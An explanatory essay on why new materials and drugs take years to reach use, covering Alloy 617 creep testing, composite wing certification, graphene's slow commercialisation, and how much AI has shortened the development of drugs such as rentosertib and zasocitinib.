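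The engineers did not have to run every test for 11.4 years, because heat speeds up creep. A common rule of thumb, the Larson-Miller parameter, says that a metal under a given load breaks at about the same value of

*T*(*C* + log₁₀ *t*),

where *T* is the temperature in kelvin, *t* is the time in hours and *C* is a constant, often close to 20. At 950 °C, or 1,223 K, a life of 100,000 hours gives 1,223 × 25 = 30,575. Raising the temperature to 1,000 °C (1,273 K) gives the same value after about 10,400 hours, or 14 months. At 1,050 °C it takes less than eight weeks.

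A hotter metal may fail for a different reason. Particles inside it can grow or dissolve, and its surface oxidises faster, so the eight-week test might measure a kind of failure that would never happen in the reactor. Code committees therefore usually let engineers extend their results to only three to five times the length of the longest tests. To cover 100,000 hours, some tests have to last 20,000 to 33,000 hours, or 2.3 to 3.8 years. For a reactor meant to run for 60 years, they would have to last about 12 years even if the committee allowed a factor of five.

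On these figures, the unavoidable wait for Alloy 617 was at most about a third of the 12 years. More people or money might have shortened the rest, which included weld tests, analysis and committee work. For the 60-year reactor, the wait alone is as long as the whole Alloy 617 project.

Water absorption poses a milder version of the problem for composites. Boeing kept some parts of the 777's tail in a chamber at 60 °C and 85% humidity until they had absorbed at least 90% of the water they could hold. The time this takes rises with the square of the thickness, so if a panel needs 50 days, one twice as thick needs 200. Hotter air would speed up absorption, but the FAA warns against temperatures that harden the resin further, because the test piece would no longer match the aircraft.

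### What simulation can replace

Computer models have already replaced much of the testing of large parts. Boeing proved the ultimate strength of the 777's tail mainly by calculation, supported by the smaller tests. The FAA lets a company skip the ultimate-load test of a component if the company has enough experience with similar designs, materials and loads, including earlier tests to ultimate load. A company can also test a large part at room temperature and use its coupon results to allow for heat and moisture.

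Regulators sometimes accept a calculation after a failed test. In February 2006 a wing of the Airbus A380, which is mostly aluminium, broke at about 1.45 times limit load, short of the required 1.5. Airbus strengthened the design and showed by analysis that the new version would pass, so it didn't have to break a second wing. Seat makers can also replace some crash tests with a computer model under FAA guidance from 2003, updated in 2018, for example when they modify a seat that has already passed.

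In each of these cases, the model predicts the behaviour of something only slightly different from what engineers had physically tested. Models are much worse at predicting when a new composite structure will break. Harris and colleagues found in 2001 that software could calculate the stresses in a complicated structure very accurately, but that predicting failure "has remained elusive".

Three experimental wing boxes fell short of ultimate load in tests. Lockheed's broke at 83% because of a tiny gap between the end of a stiffener and a rib. The strains in McDonnell Douglas's box closely matched a computer model, which also predicted when the skin would start to buckle, but the box broke at 93%, and the failure began at damage that nobody could see. In 2000 a much larger box from Boeing reached 97%, which was within the model's margin of error. The results improved, but if a model is off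 by a few per cent, a wing that it predicts will pass can still fail the legal requirement.

Software has improved since then, but the goals have stayed modest. In the second half of the 2010s, NASA worked with Boeing and other companies on better failure predictions, faster inspection and more reliable manufacturing. It hoped that together these would cut the time to develop and certify composite structures by 30%.

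Engineers still start testing a new material by breaking small samples, called coupons. In September 2025 NCAMP published *Toray 3960 T1100GC 24K 71E Unidirectional Prepreg* (Chavez-Salas and Castillo, 2025), a 181-page statistical report on tests of a newer Toray prepreg. A manufacturer that wants to use a new material in a wing must also test for hidden damage and, unless it has already tested something very similar, load a large part of the wing to ultimate load.

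Regulators trust a model only to the extent that tests on similar structures have confirmed it. Simulation therefore saves more work on a later version of a familiar wing than on a material that has never flown.

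## Making a new material at scale: graphene since 2004

Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Graphite, the main ingredient of pencil lead, is a stack of these sheets. In 2004 Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov of the University of Manchester used sticky tape to peel single sheets off a piece of graphite. Graphene is far stronger than steel, conducts heat extremely well and lets through almost all light. Newspapers predicted bendable phones and much faster computers.

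By 2026 shops sold running shoes, headphones and phones that contained graphene, but the faster computers expected from it had not arrived. Most of these products needed no approval comparable to a drug's, so most of the lag must have had causes other than regulatory approval.

### From sticky tape to phones

Geim and Novoselov won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2010. In 2013 the European Union launched the Graphene Flagship, a ten-year, €1 billion project to turn the research into products, with half the money from the EU and half from national governments. By September 2023 the project had spent €400 million of the EU's share, according to Science|Business' *The Ecosystem* (2023). The Graphene Flagship's *Ten years of research, innovation and collaboration* reports 108 products, 20 new companies and 387 patent applications.

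The Graphene Flagship also commissioned a study of its economic impact, and says it added €5.8 billion to the European economy, 14.5 times what the EU invested. But the €5.8 billion comes from €1.4 billion of investment from all sources, so the fairer ratio is about four. Worldwide sales of graphene were only a few hundred million dollars a year, so most of the benefit must have come from something else, such as the research spending itself.

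The project's managers were more cautious about sales. In a brochure published before 2020, the Graphene Flagship said full-scale commercial use was "several years in the future", and it repeated the phrase in a later edition (Graphene Flagship, 2022).

Graphene has done best as an additive and as a heat spreader. Head was selling tennis rackets with graphene in the frame by 2013. In 2018 Huawei launched the Mate 20 X, a phone with a graphene film that carries heat away from the chips (Graphene-Info, *Huawei's new Mate 20 X uses graphene film cooling technology*). The film's Chinese supplier could make 260 tonnes of graphene a year, and Graphene-Info reported that Huawei would need almost all of it.

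Printed Electronics World's *Prosumer Applications Lead Early Adoption of Graphene* (2025) lists newer products, including headphones, safety boots, kayaks and a gaming laptop. The benefit is easy to measure in some of them. The BAC Mono R, a British sports car, has 44 body panels made of carbon fibre with added graphene, which weigh 32 kg instead of 41 kg, but BAC planned to build only 40 of the cars. In shoes and sports equipment, it is hard to tell how much of the appeal comes from the material rather than its name.

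Estimates of the graphene market vary widely. McKenzie's *Why graphene is finally coming good as the wonder material* puts it at about $100 million in 2022, while the Graphene Flagship puts it at $380 million for the same year, though both figures come from the Flagship's own market research. MarketPublishers (2026), which sells market reports, values heat-spreading films alone at $1.2 billion in 2025.

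Part of the disagreement probably comes from what people count as graphene. A heat-spreading film is usually tens of micrometres thick. One layer of graphene is about 0.345 nanometres thick, so a 35-micrometre film contains about 100,000 layers and is much closer to graphite.

*From Production to Market* (2026), a review by chemical engineers at Adelaide University, estimates that the world makes 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes of graphene and related materials a year, about 70% of it in China. It puts 2023 sales at $196 million. If both figures are roughly right, the average price is under $10 a kilogram, so most of this material must be cheap powder.

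Electronics use almost none of that tonnage. A square metre of graphene weighs 0.77 milligrams, so a layer covering a 4-inch wafer weighs about six millionths of a gram. In 2018 the Spanish company Graphenea charged $7,950 for a 4-inch wafer, according to Physics World's *The value of sorting graphene flakes from fakes*. Companies first hoped to sell graphene films for transistors and touchscreens. IDTechEx's *Graphene Market* reports that both uses had setbacks and the films are starting to sell in sensors and optical devices. Paragraf, a British company that makes graphene sensors for magnetic fields, raised $55 million in 2025, according to *The Global Graphene Market 2026-2036*.

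Few producers make money. NanoXplore of Canada, one of the largest, lost C$9.7 million on revenue of C$128.9 million in the year to June 2025 (Goyal, *NanoXplore (TSX:GRA) Delivers CAD 128.9 Million in Revenue and Improved Margins*, 2025). Much of that revenue came from plastic and composite parts, not from graphene powder. Some new plants are tiny. One that opened in Brisbane in 2026 should make 10 tonnes a year (Graphene Manufacturing Group, *GMG Reaches Major Commercial Milestone with On-Time Startup*, 2026), and one in Sharjah can make about one tonne (MEED, *Dana Gas starts graphene production in Sharjah*, 2026).

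### Flakes, powders and films

The flakes that made graphene famous were peeled from graphite with sticky tape. They were nearly perfect but tiny, and researchers searched for the best ones under a microscope. Sticky tape can't produce the tonnes of powder a paint company needs or the unbroken, wafer-wide film a chip company needs, so producers had to develop two separate kinds of manufacturing. They also have to get the quality right in every batch, whereas a software company can copy its product exactly.

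Most producers of graphene powder treat graphite with strong oxidising chemicals, which push its layers apart. The result is graphene oxide, which has oxygen atoms attached and barely conducts electricity. Heat or further chemicals remove most of the oxygen but leave holes in the sheets. Other producers break up graphite in a liquid, which does less damage but gives a mixture of thick and thin flakes.

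The customer then has to mix the powder into plastic, rubber or concrete. Graphene sheets stick to one another, and cracks can start at the clumps, so a badly mixed additive can weaken the product. Getting an even mixture may require different solvents or new equipment, as Printed Electronics World explains.

Film producers usually pass a gas such as methane over hot copper foil, and the carbon settles on the copper as a single layer. To make a chip, they then have to move that layer onto a silicon wafer. They usually coat the graphene with plastic, dissolve the copper, lay the film on the wafer and wash the plastic off. The film can tear or wrinkle during the transfer, and traces of plastic and metal stay on it. Every atom in graphene is on the surface, so these traces affect it more than they would a thicker material. Paragraf avoids the transfer by growing graphene directly on the wafer.

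Published research often makes this look easier than it is. *These Graphene Experts Are Trying to Close the Reproducibility Gap* (Peplow, 2026) describes laboratories that report one "hero device" and leave out dozens of failures. Amaia Zurutuza, Graphenea's scientific director, told Peplow that when the company tries to repeat published results, they are often not as good as they seem. The EU has paid for a €20 million pilot line to develop reliable methods for whole wafers.

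### The missing band gap

Better manufacturing would not have put ordinary graphene into computer processors. Transistors in a processor have to switch current on and off. In silicon, electrons need about 1.1 electronvolts of energy, called the band gap, before they can carry current. This gap lets a silicon transistor block nearly all the current when it is off. Graphene has no band gap, so some current always flows.

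A typical graphene transistor carries roughly ten times as much current when it is on as when it is off. Processors need an on/off ratio of at least 10,000, because they contain billions of transistors and even a small leak in each would waste a lot of power.

Cutting graphene into narrow ribbons creates a band gap. The gap in electronvolts is roughly 1 divided by the width in nanometres, so even half of silicon's gap requires a ribbon about 2 nanometres wide. At that width, rough edges slow the electrons down, and graphene loses much of its advantage. In 2024 researchers at Georgia Tech and Tianjin University reported a form of graphene on silicon carbide with a gap of about 0.6 electronvolts. It may lead to useful transistors, but it is a new laboratory result, and commercial use would still take time. Other thin materials, such as molybdenum disulphide, have a band gap without any special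 treatment.

This problem was foreseeable, because the physicist Philip Wallace had calculated in 1947 that a single layer of graphite would have no band gap. Sensors and radio circuits can work without one, but processors, the source of much of the early excitement, need one.

### Powder that was mostly graphite

In 2018 Kauling, Novoselov and colleagues, a team led from the National University of Singapore, published a test of graphene from 60 companies in the Americas, Asia and Europe. They tested only powders and liquids that producers had made by splitting graphite in a liquid. They measured the flakes' size and thickness with microscopes and used other instruments to look for defects and contamination. They counted a flake as graphene if it had fewer than ten layers.

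In a study led by Antonio Castro Neto, no company's product was more than 50% graphene. Physics World reported that most samples contained less than 10%, while Gizmodo reported that this was true for only a third of the companies. Most of the material was thin graphite, often with impurities. Castro Neto said it was unclear whether the producers knew this.

Peter Bøggild, a Danish physicist who was not involved, noted that the paper did not explain how the team chose the companies, so it may have missed some good ones. Chemistry World's *An independent view on the graphene war* objected that selling low-grade graphene is not necessarily misleading. A paint company may accept thicker flakes if they stop rust, but it still needs each delivery to match the last.

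Later tests found similar problems. *Investigation of Commercial Graphenes* (Parker, Leich and colleagues, 2020) examined five products from companies that offered to supply tonnes a year, and found a lot of graphite-like material in all five. *Graphene oxide classification and standardization* found that only 4 of 34 graphene oxide samples roughly matched their labels.

Bøggild compared the graphene market to a world in which anyone could sell antibiotics without quality checks. Buyers who cannot tell good graphene powder from bad will usually choose the cheaper one. If it fails, they may conclude that graphene does not work and stop buying from honest producers too. A regulator would have delayed the first products, but it might have helped the good ones sell sooner.

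Standards could serve some of the same purpose, but they came late. The International Organization for Standardization published its definitions in 2017, 13 years after Geim and Novoselov isolated graphene. Agreeing on a definition was also easier than measuring whether a product met it. The recommended methods examine a few flakes at a time with expensive instruments, while a producer may sell powder by the tonne. Even for simple measurements, results can vary between laboratories. Peplow reports a test in which 17 laboratories used the same technique on pieces of a single wafer and got widely differing results.

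Producers still publish little about what they sell. Of the 60 whose websites the Adelaide team studied, 14 gave no measured properties and 32 offered no laboratory evidence for their claims. The team considers quality and standards a bigger barrier than the ability to make enough material. The surveys can't prove that, because they measured how much bad powder was on sale but not how many customers would have bought good powder at a higher price.

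### Registration and older materials

Graphene is subject to regulation. In the EU, a company that makes or imports more than a tonne of a chemical a year has to register it and supply safety data, with more data required for larger amounts. In the United States, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency before it makes a new chemical, and since 2016 the agency has had to reach a decision on the risk before production can start. These rules concern harm to people and the environment, so a company does not have to prove that its graphene improves a product, for example by making a tyre last longer. Some uses face stricter checks. Brain implants need approval as medical devices, and aircraft parts need certification.

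Customers also have their own tests. Battery makers, for example, want to detect bad powder from a supplier before it is in a million cars. NanoXplore dropped a $100 million project to make battery graphite, a product related to graphene, partly because of "prolonged qualification cycles", according to Alpha Spread's *NanoXplore Inc*.

Graphene also has to compete with materials that already work. Carbon black, a cheap form of soot, strengthens rubber and makes plastics conduct electricity. Factories make more than ten million tonnes of it a year, several hundred times the output of graphene. A concrete or paint company with thin profit margins will pay little extra for a better material. Low sales then keep graphene plants small, which keeps the price high.

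Sometimes the need for a new material disappears while it is still in development. In 2011 McKenzie ran a company that made LED lights and went to a workshop on using graphene to cool them. LEDs then gave off more heat than light. By 2020 they had improved enough that a bulb needed only 5 watts and gave off barely 2 watts of heat, so it hardly needed cooling.

### Does a new material take twenty years?

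The claim that new materials take about twenty years to get from invention to wide use comes largely from Thomas Eagar, a metallurgist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1995 he listed nine materials, from the mid-19th century to the late 20th, that had each taken about that long, including vulcanised rubber, Teflon, titanium and Velcro.

Alexander King, a materials scientist at Iowa State University, replied in 2019 that twenty years was not the norm and might not even be the most common result. He gave examples of materials that had reached the market much faster.

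| Material | Count starts | Count ends | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neodymium magnets (King) | Discovery, 1984 | Commercial production, 1986 | 2 |
| Aluminium-cerium casting alloys (King) | First idea, 2014 | Commercial use, 2017 | 3 |
| Graphene in tennis rackets | Isolation, 2004 | On sale, 2013 | 9 |
| Tin-silver-copper solder (King) | Invention, 1994 | Worldwide standard in electronics, 2006 | 12 |
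| Graphene film in phones | Isolation, 2004 | On sale, 2018 | 14 |
| Vulcanised rubber (Eagar) | Invention, 1839 | Wide use, late 1850s | About 20 |
| Titanium (Eagar) | Mid-1940s | Wide use, mid-1960s | About 20 |
| Teflon (Eagar) | Discovery, 1938 | Wide use, early 1960s | More than 20 |
| Graphene in computer processors | Isolation, 2004 | Not yet | 22 so far |

Eagar and King partly disagree because they stop counting at different points. Eagar counted until a material was widely used, while King's two fastest cases end when companies began to make or use the material. Companies began to make or use graphene within nine years, but it is not yet widely used in most of its applications.

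The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tried to fix the start and end points in NIST's *Quantitative Benchmark for Time to Market (QBTM) for New Materials Innovation* (2016). Without a consistent way to measure that time, nobody could tell whether the Materials Genome Initiative had halved it. NIST divided the path into four stages:

1. Design starts when someone states the intention to find a material for a particular use, and ends with one or more candidates.
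2. Development ends with a composition and a method that are ready to try in a factory.
3. Manufacturing ends with a fixed process and a specification.
4. Deployment ends when a complete product that uses the material goes on sale.

NIST first called the opening stage "discovery". It renamed the stage after studying a high-strength steel and a phone glass, because in both cases engineers had set out to meet a known need rather than stumbled on something new.

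That choice matters a great deal for graphene. Geim and Novoselov were not trying to cool phones, so NIST's count for Huawei's film would start only when someone decided to develop a better heat spreader. It would exclude the years after 2004 in which nobody had that use in mind. The method suits a company that wants to know how quickly its engineers work, but it leaves out much of the wait between a discovery and its benefits.

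### Waiting customers and easy tests

All of King's fast materials had a customer waiting. Magnet makers wanted to replace samarium-cobalt, which had become hard to produce. Foundries wanted an aluminium alloy that did not need heat treatment after casting, because the heat can distort the part. Eagar's materials had remarkable properties, but no existing product urgently needed them. The same was true of graphene at first.

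Regulation made lead-free solder spread faster by creating demand for it. The usual solder was a mixture of tin and lead, and European rules that took effect in July 2006 banned lead from most new electronics. The replacement melts at about 217 °C instead of 183 °C, so factories had to change their ovens and some components. They managed this partly because electronics companies redesign their products often anyway.

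An early customer can also save research time. King describes a search for a new red phosphor, the powder that produces red light in fluorescent lamps. Researchers planned to make and test 12 kinds of material. A lamp manufacturer quickly ruled out nine of them for technical or business reasons, which cut the laboratory work by 75%.

King's materials also had fairly easy tests to pass compared with a new material for an aircraft wing. A company can check a magnet's strength in minutes, and a failed solder joint in a music player is unlikely to kill anyone. The European ban did not cover medical devices until 2014, and it still exempts military and space equipment, where engineers worried about how lead-free joints would age. But the exemptions also removed the pressure to switch, so we can't separate the effects of demand and testing in the case of solder.

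Reactor designers were waiting for Alloy 617, a metal for very hot nuclear reactors, but qualifying it still took about 12 years. Graphene paint and sports equipment needed only light testing, but few customers had a pressing need for them.

A customer waiting for a material may be able to shorten even demanding tests if it controls the whole project. James Warren, who directs NIST's work on the Materials Genome Initiative, told the ACerS Bulletin (2021) about an aerospace company that designs new materials and rocket engines together. He thought the company had cut the time to get a material into use from about 30 years to 18 months. He gave the figures from memory and did not name the company or the materials, so they are at best a rough indication of what is possible.

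The lists are a poor guide to how long a typical material takes, because they include only successes. King accepted that a study of every material from the laboratory would find many that took more than 20 years or never sold. King was also personally connected to some of the examples, having directed the research institute that developed the aluminium-cerium alloys and co-authored the paper on them.

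Recent examples are biased towards short lags in another way. An alloy that researchers thought of in 2014 could appear in an article from January 2019 only if it reached the market in less than five years. Suppose half of all new materials take 4 years and the other half take 40. Anyone who looks only at materials invented in the past decade and already on sale will find an average of 4 years, when the true average is 22.

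A fair estimate would require following every material that laboratories reported in a given year, including the failures. Researchers can do something like this for drugs, because companies usually have to register their clinical trials. Nobody keeps a similar register of new materials.

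## AI-designed drugs and the trials they still need

Companies can now use AI to find a promising molecule in a fraction of the usual time, but they still have to test it in people, as they would any other drug candidate. In October 2026, no AI-discovered or AI-designed drug had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. A few had reached Phase III, which now makes it possible to estimate how much of the path from discovery to approval AI has shortened.

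### Rentosertib

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, or IPF, gradually scars the lungs, and patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the damage but do not reverse it. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to look for a new treatment. Its software ranked possible targets by combining molecular data from scarred tissue with published papers and patents. The top-ranked target was TNIK, an enzyme that other researchers had studied mainly in cancer. A second program proposed molecules that might block TNIK, and chemists made and tested the promising ones. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports that getting from the discovery of the target to a drug candidate took about 18 months.

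The candidate, rentosertib, was first tested in healthy volunteers, including 78 in one Phase I trial. In a small, early Phase II trial (Phase IIa), 71 patients at 22 Chinese hospitals then took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about equally common in all four groups. It also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. This rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in the 17 on placebo, according to Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives about 80 mL as the threshold for a gain that matters to patients.

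With so few patients, the result is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the 60 mg group and from −116.1 to 75.6 mL for the placebo group. The difference between the groups, roughly calculated from these figures, is 119 mL, with an interval from −11 to 248 mL, so it could be due to chance. Lung measurements are also noisy. In two patients, the results differed by more than 600 mL between the screening visit and the start of treatment.

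Other IPF drugs have looked good at this stage and then failed. Ziritaxestat seemed to halt the decline in lung capacity in a 12-week trial with 23 patients. Its developers then enrolled 1,306 patients in two Phase III trials, which they stopped early, in 2021. The drug did not slow the disease.

Insilico Medicine (2026) expects to enrol 320 patients in its own Phase III trial and treat them for 52 weeks. The trial will run at 47 Chinese centres, and its main endpoint is the yearly rate of decline in forced vital capacity, according to Respiratory Therapy. The first patient took the drug in September 2026. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results, and one of the lead investigators expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III if all goes well.

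| Stage | Approximate dates | Years |
|---|---|---|
| From the search for a target to a candidate | Mid-2019 to end of 2020 | 1.5 |
| From candidate to first human test | 2021 | 1.0 |
| Phase I and preparation for Phase IIa | End of 2021 to June 2023 | 1.5 |
| Phase IIa | June 2023 to August 2024 | 1.2 |
| Gap before Phase III | August 2024 to September 2026 | 2.1 |
| Phase III, up to the main results | September 2026 to October 2029 (expected) | 3.1 |
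| Application and review | October 2029 to September 2030 (expected) | 0.9 |
| Total | | 11.3 |

### How much time AI saved

The 18 months that Insilico advertises make up about 13% of rentosertib's expected path. Insilico says the same work usually takes 2.5 to 4 years, *TechBio 3.0* gives 3 to 5 years, and Santoro (2026), in an essay for the economics site ProMarket, gives 4 to 6. The saving could therefore be from 1 to 4.5 years, and the lowest estimate comes from Insilico's own baseline.

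The stage lengths from Paul and colleagues allow a fairer comparison, because they include the laboratory and animal tests that follow the choice of a candidate. They total 5.5 years from the start of discovery to the first human test, while Rentosertib took about 2.5. Without that three-year reduction, its path would take about 14.3 years instead of 11.3. AI therefore shortened the total by about a fifth, a speed-up factor of roughly 1.3.

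None of the later stages looks unusually fast. Rentosertib should take about 8.8 years from its first human test to approval, while the median for drugs the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020 was 8.3. The two years between Phase IIa and Phase III cancelled most of the time Insilico had saved earlier. That gap would probably have been longer if the company had run a Phase IIb trial, a larger test that usually settles the dose. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that it skipped this step in China, but that decision had nothing to do with how the molecule was designed.

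The location of the trials also affected their speed. Insilico's chief executive told GEN in *Insilico Plans Pivotal Trial for AI-Based IPF Candidate* that the company chose China because it has many IPF patients and an "extremely efficient patient enrollment process". The Chinese hospitals enrolled all 71 patients within nine months. A similar American trial of the same drug was still recruiting when Insilico published the Chinese results in June 2025.

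Insilico has become a little faster since rentosertib and now takes an average of 13 months to reach a candidate. That pace would have saved rentosertib another five months out of more than 11 years. The larger effect is on the number of candidates. The company makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per project, and by July 2026 it had nominated 31 candidates and had clearance to start human trials with 13 of them. AI may do more to increase the number of drugs ready for clinical trials than to shorten the time any one drug spends in them.

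### Zasocitinib and the dispute over the AI label

Takeda's zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is much closer to the market. The FDA is due to decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), and AIAIAI.FYI still listed it as under review on 18 November 2026. In two pivotal trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. A trial also compared it with deucravacitinib, an approved pill with the same target. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib, according to *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* by Stein Gold (2026), the trial's principal investigator.

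If the FDA approves zasocitinib, many people will call it the first AI-designed drug. Graham Heap, who leads the programme at Takeda, told Dermatology Times that AI had massively increased the number of compounds researchers could design and screen. But Peter Tummino, president of research at Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug, said that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound from 2020.

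Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds with a mixture of machine learning and physics-based simulation, which uses the forces between atoms to calculate how tightly a molecule should bind to its target. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, traces zasocitinib to simulations that Nimbus and the software company Schrödinger began around 2016. Zasocitinib is better described as a drug designed with computational methods, including AI. Its approval would be good evidence that such methods can improve a molecule, but weak evidence that AI can work out what causes a disease, because the drug's target, an enzyme called TYK2, was already well known.

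The dates do not suggest that computers sped up the early work much. About four years passed between the first simulations and the compound, close to the usual 4.5 years for discovery. Zasocitinib then took about seven years to reach an FDA decision, roughly two years less than expected from the estimates by Paul and colleagues. Part of that difference is probably due to the disease, because doctors can see within 16 weeks whether a patient's skin has cleared.

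In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in what it called the world's first Phase III trial of a "generative AI-driven" drug, although Generate Biomedicines had given the first Phase III dose of its asthma antibody GB-0895 in January. Generate says it used AI to optimise the antibody, which acts on a known target. Using AI in the design will not shorten the antibody's two Phase III trials. Generate plans to enrol 786 people in each and expects results in late 2028 or early 2029.

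### Success rates so far

AI could also save time by producing fewer failures. The best-known early evidence is a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules. Between 80% and 90% succeeded in Phase I, and about 40% in Phase II. But only ten molecules had finished Phase II, so the true Phase II rate could be anywhere between about 12% and 74%. Santoro reports that the consultants assumed ordinary success rates in Phase III and concluded that AI roughly doubled the chance of approval, from 5–10% to 9–18%.

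In a more careful analysis in 2026, IQVIA checked that each programme had really used AI, then compared small companies' AI programmes with other programmes at similar companies. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI programmes succeeded in Phase I, well above the rate for the others. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, and too few AI drugs had finished Phase III to compare. Roland (2026) warns in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that the sample is small and that industry-wide success rates did not change.

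The table below combines both sets of results with the ordinary success rates for Phase III and review and the usual length of each stage. For IQVIA's programmes, it uses the ordinary Phase II rate of 28%.

| Programmes | Phase I success | Phase II success | Likelihood of approval | Programme-years per approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drugs | 47.3% | 28% | 6.7% | 68 |
| AI, with IQVIA's Phase I rate | 75% | 28% | 10.6% | 55 |
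| AI, with Boston Consulting Group's rates | 85% | 40% | 17.2% | 39 |

In all three rows, a successful drug still takes 10.5 years from first human test to approval. Patients therefore get it sooner only if companies would otherwise have tried the failed drugs one after another, or lacked the money to try them all.

Much of the difference between 55 and 39 programme-years depends on which Phase II success rate is considered normal. Santoro treats 40% as ordinary, and Wong and colleagues' phase-by-phase method gave 38.2%. By that standard, AI drugs have shown an advantage only in Phase I.

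This pattern plausibly arises because researchers have a great deal of data on the chemistry that determines whether a molecule is stable and binds to its target, but understand much less about the biology that determines whether blocking that target helps patients. IQVIA's sample also provides limited evidence on AI's choice of targets, since most of its programmes used AI to design a molecule for a known target.

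Roland points out that the Phase II success rate of AI programmes did not drop, as it should have if their better Phase I results came from companies simply pushing weak drugs into Phase II. But several prominent candidates have failed. Recursion, one of the field's best-known companies, dropped its lead AI-discovered drug in 2025 after early signs of benefit did not last. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, which Verge Genomics found using AI, got no further than an early trial.

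### Can better drugs make trials faster?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to save much more time. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he speculated that clinical trials would become much faster as AI got better at designing drugs, and that "they will take one year". Teslo replied that Amodei was confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. Even a company that is certain its drug works must recruit patients, treat them and wait for the outcome.

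Amodei's best argument is about the size of the effect. He wrote in a 2024 essay that trials are slow partly because researchers have to evaluate drugs that barely work, and that drugs with large effects tend to move faster. The statistics support him up to a point. For a measurement such as lung capacity, the number of patients a trial needs in each of two groups is

2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)²*σ*² / *δ*²,

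where *σ* is the standard deviation between patients, *δ* is the effect the researchers want to detect, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ are 1.96 and 1.28, as in the formula for event-driven trials. Doubling the effect cuts the number of patients by three quarters.

AJMC (2025) reported that nerandomilast, another IPF drug, reduced the loss of lung capacity by 68.8 mL in a 52-week trial with 1,177 patients. If the standard deviation is 250 mL, a trial needs about 276 patients per group to detect an effect of that size, but only 93 per group to detect an effect of 119 mL, the difference in rentosertib's Phase IIa. Hospitals in the rentosertib trial each enrolled about 0.36 patients a month. At that rate, 47 hospitals would take 33 months to fill the larger trial and 11 months to fill the smaller one. Adding a year to treat the last patient brings the totals to 45 and 23 months. A more effective drug could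 therefore roughly halve the length of the trial, so the chance of success and the speed of trials are more closely linked than Teslo suggests.

Insilico is treating its patients for 52 weeks, like the developers of nerandomilast. A stronger drug would show a difference sooner, so in principle the trial could treat patients for less time, but doctors want to know whether the benefit lasts.

The need to show that a drug is safe also limits how quickly it can be approved. Zasocitinib's effect is so large that a trial with about 13 patients in each group would probably have detected it, but its Phase III programme included nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). If none of 13 patients taking a drug has a certain side effect, the true rate could still be as high as one in five, whereas if none of 3,000 has it, the rate is probably below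 one in 1,000. For long-term drugs against diseases that are not life-threatening, international guidelines call for about 1,500 people to have taken the drug before approval, at least 100 of them for a year. Such a drug could hardly get from first human test to approval within one year, however well it worked.

Teslo accepts that researchers can stop a trial early if interim results are overwhelming, and that the FDA may then move faster. She does not consider this a general solution, because many outcomes take years to appear. Osteoporosis is her main example, and ageing is the extreme case. To show that a drug lengthens healthy life, researchers would have to follow many people for decades. If AI makes drug design cheap but trials stay slow, she expects investors to favour diseases with quick endpoints even more than they do now.

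A high success rate could also save time by making it practical to overlap Phases II and III, a benefit Teslo does not discuss. If 90% of drugs succeeded in Phase II, a company that overlapped the phases, as the makers of the Covid-19 vaccines did, would waste only a tenth of its Phase III money. It could save most of the time spent on Phase II and the gap after it, which would be more than three years on the average figures. So far, AI has not improved Phase II success rates enough for anyone to try this.

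Teslo doubts that AI will reach such rates without many more early trials. Developers train most AI systems for drug discovery on laboratory and animal data, which often fail to predict what happens in people. Better predictions require patient data, much of which can come only from trials. Each round of improvement therefore takes at least as long as a trial.

Rentosertib's development partly supports Teslo's argument. In the Phase IIa trial, researchers measured proteins in patients' blood and found that COL1A1, which is involved in scarring, fell most in those whose lung capacity improved. This finding could help later trials choose patients or detect a benefit sooner, but it required giving the drug to people. However, Insilico found the drug's target using existing human tissue data, without first running a trial. Hospitals, companies and biobanks hold a lot of human data that AI developers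 have not yet used, so the first improvements may come faster than her argument implies.

A single trial of a strong drug for a disease like psoriasis could plausibly take one year. Getting from the first human test to approval will take much longer for most diseases, at least until regulators accept earlier signs of benefit and less evidence on long-term safety.

### Using AI to run trials

AI can also shorten trials without improving the drugs. Companies use it to search medical records for suitable patients, choose hospitals likely to recruit well, write regulatory documents and clean up data. These tasks take up much of the time in clinical development, so AI could save a lot of time.

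Formation Bio, whose backers include Sam Altman, buys promising drugs and uses AI to run their trials. The company claims to save up to 50% of a trial's time by speeding up administration and analysis (Perrigo 2026, *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials*). The AI does not shorten the period in which patients take the drug. Formation Bio has sold one drug to Sanofi in a deal worth €545 million, and it had a minority stake in another that Eli Lilly bought. The prices suggest that the company picks good drugs, but they do not measure the time it saves.

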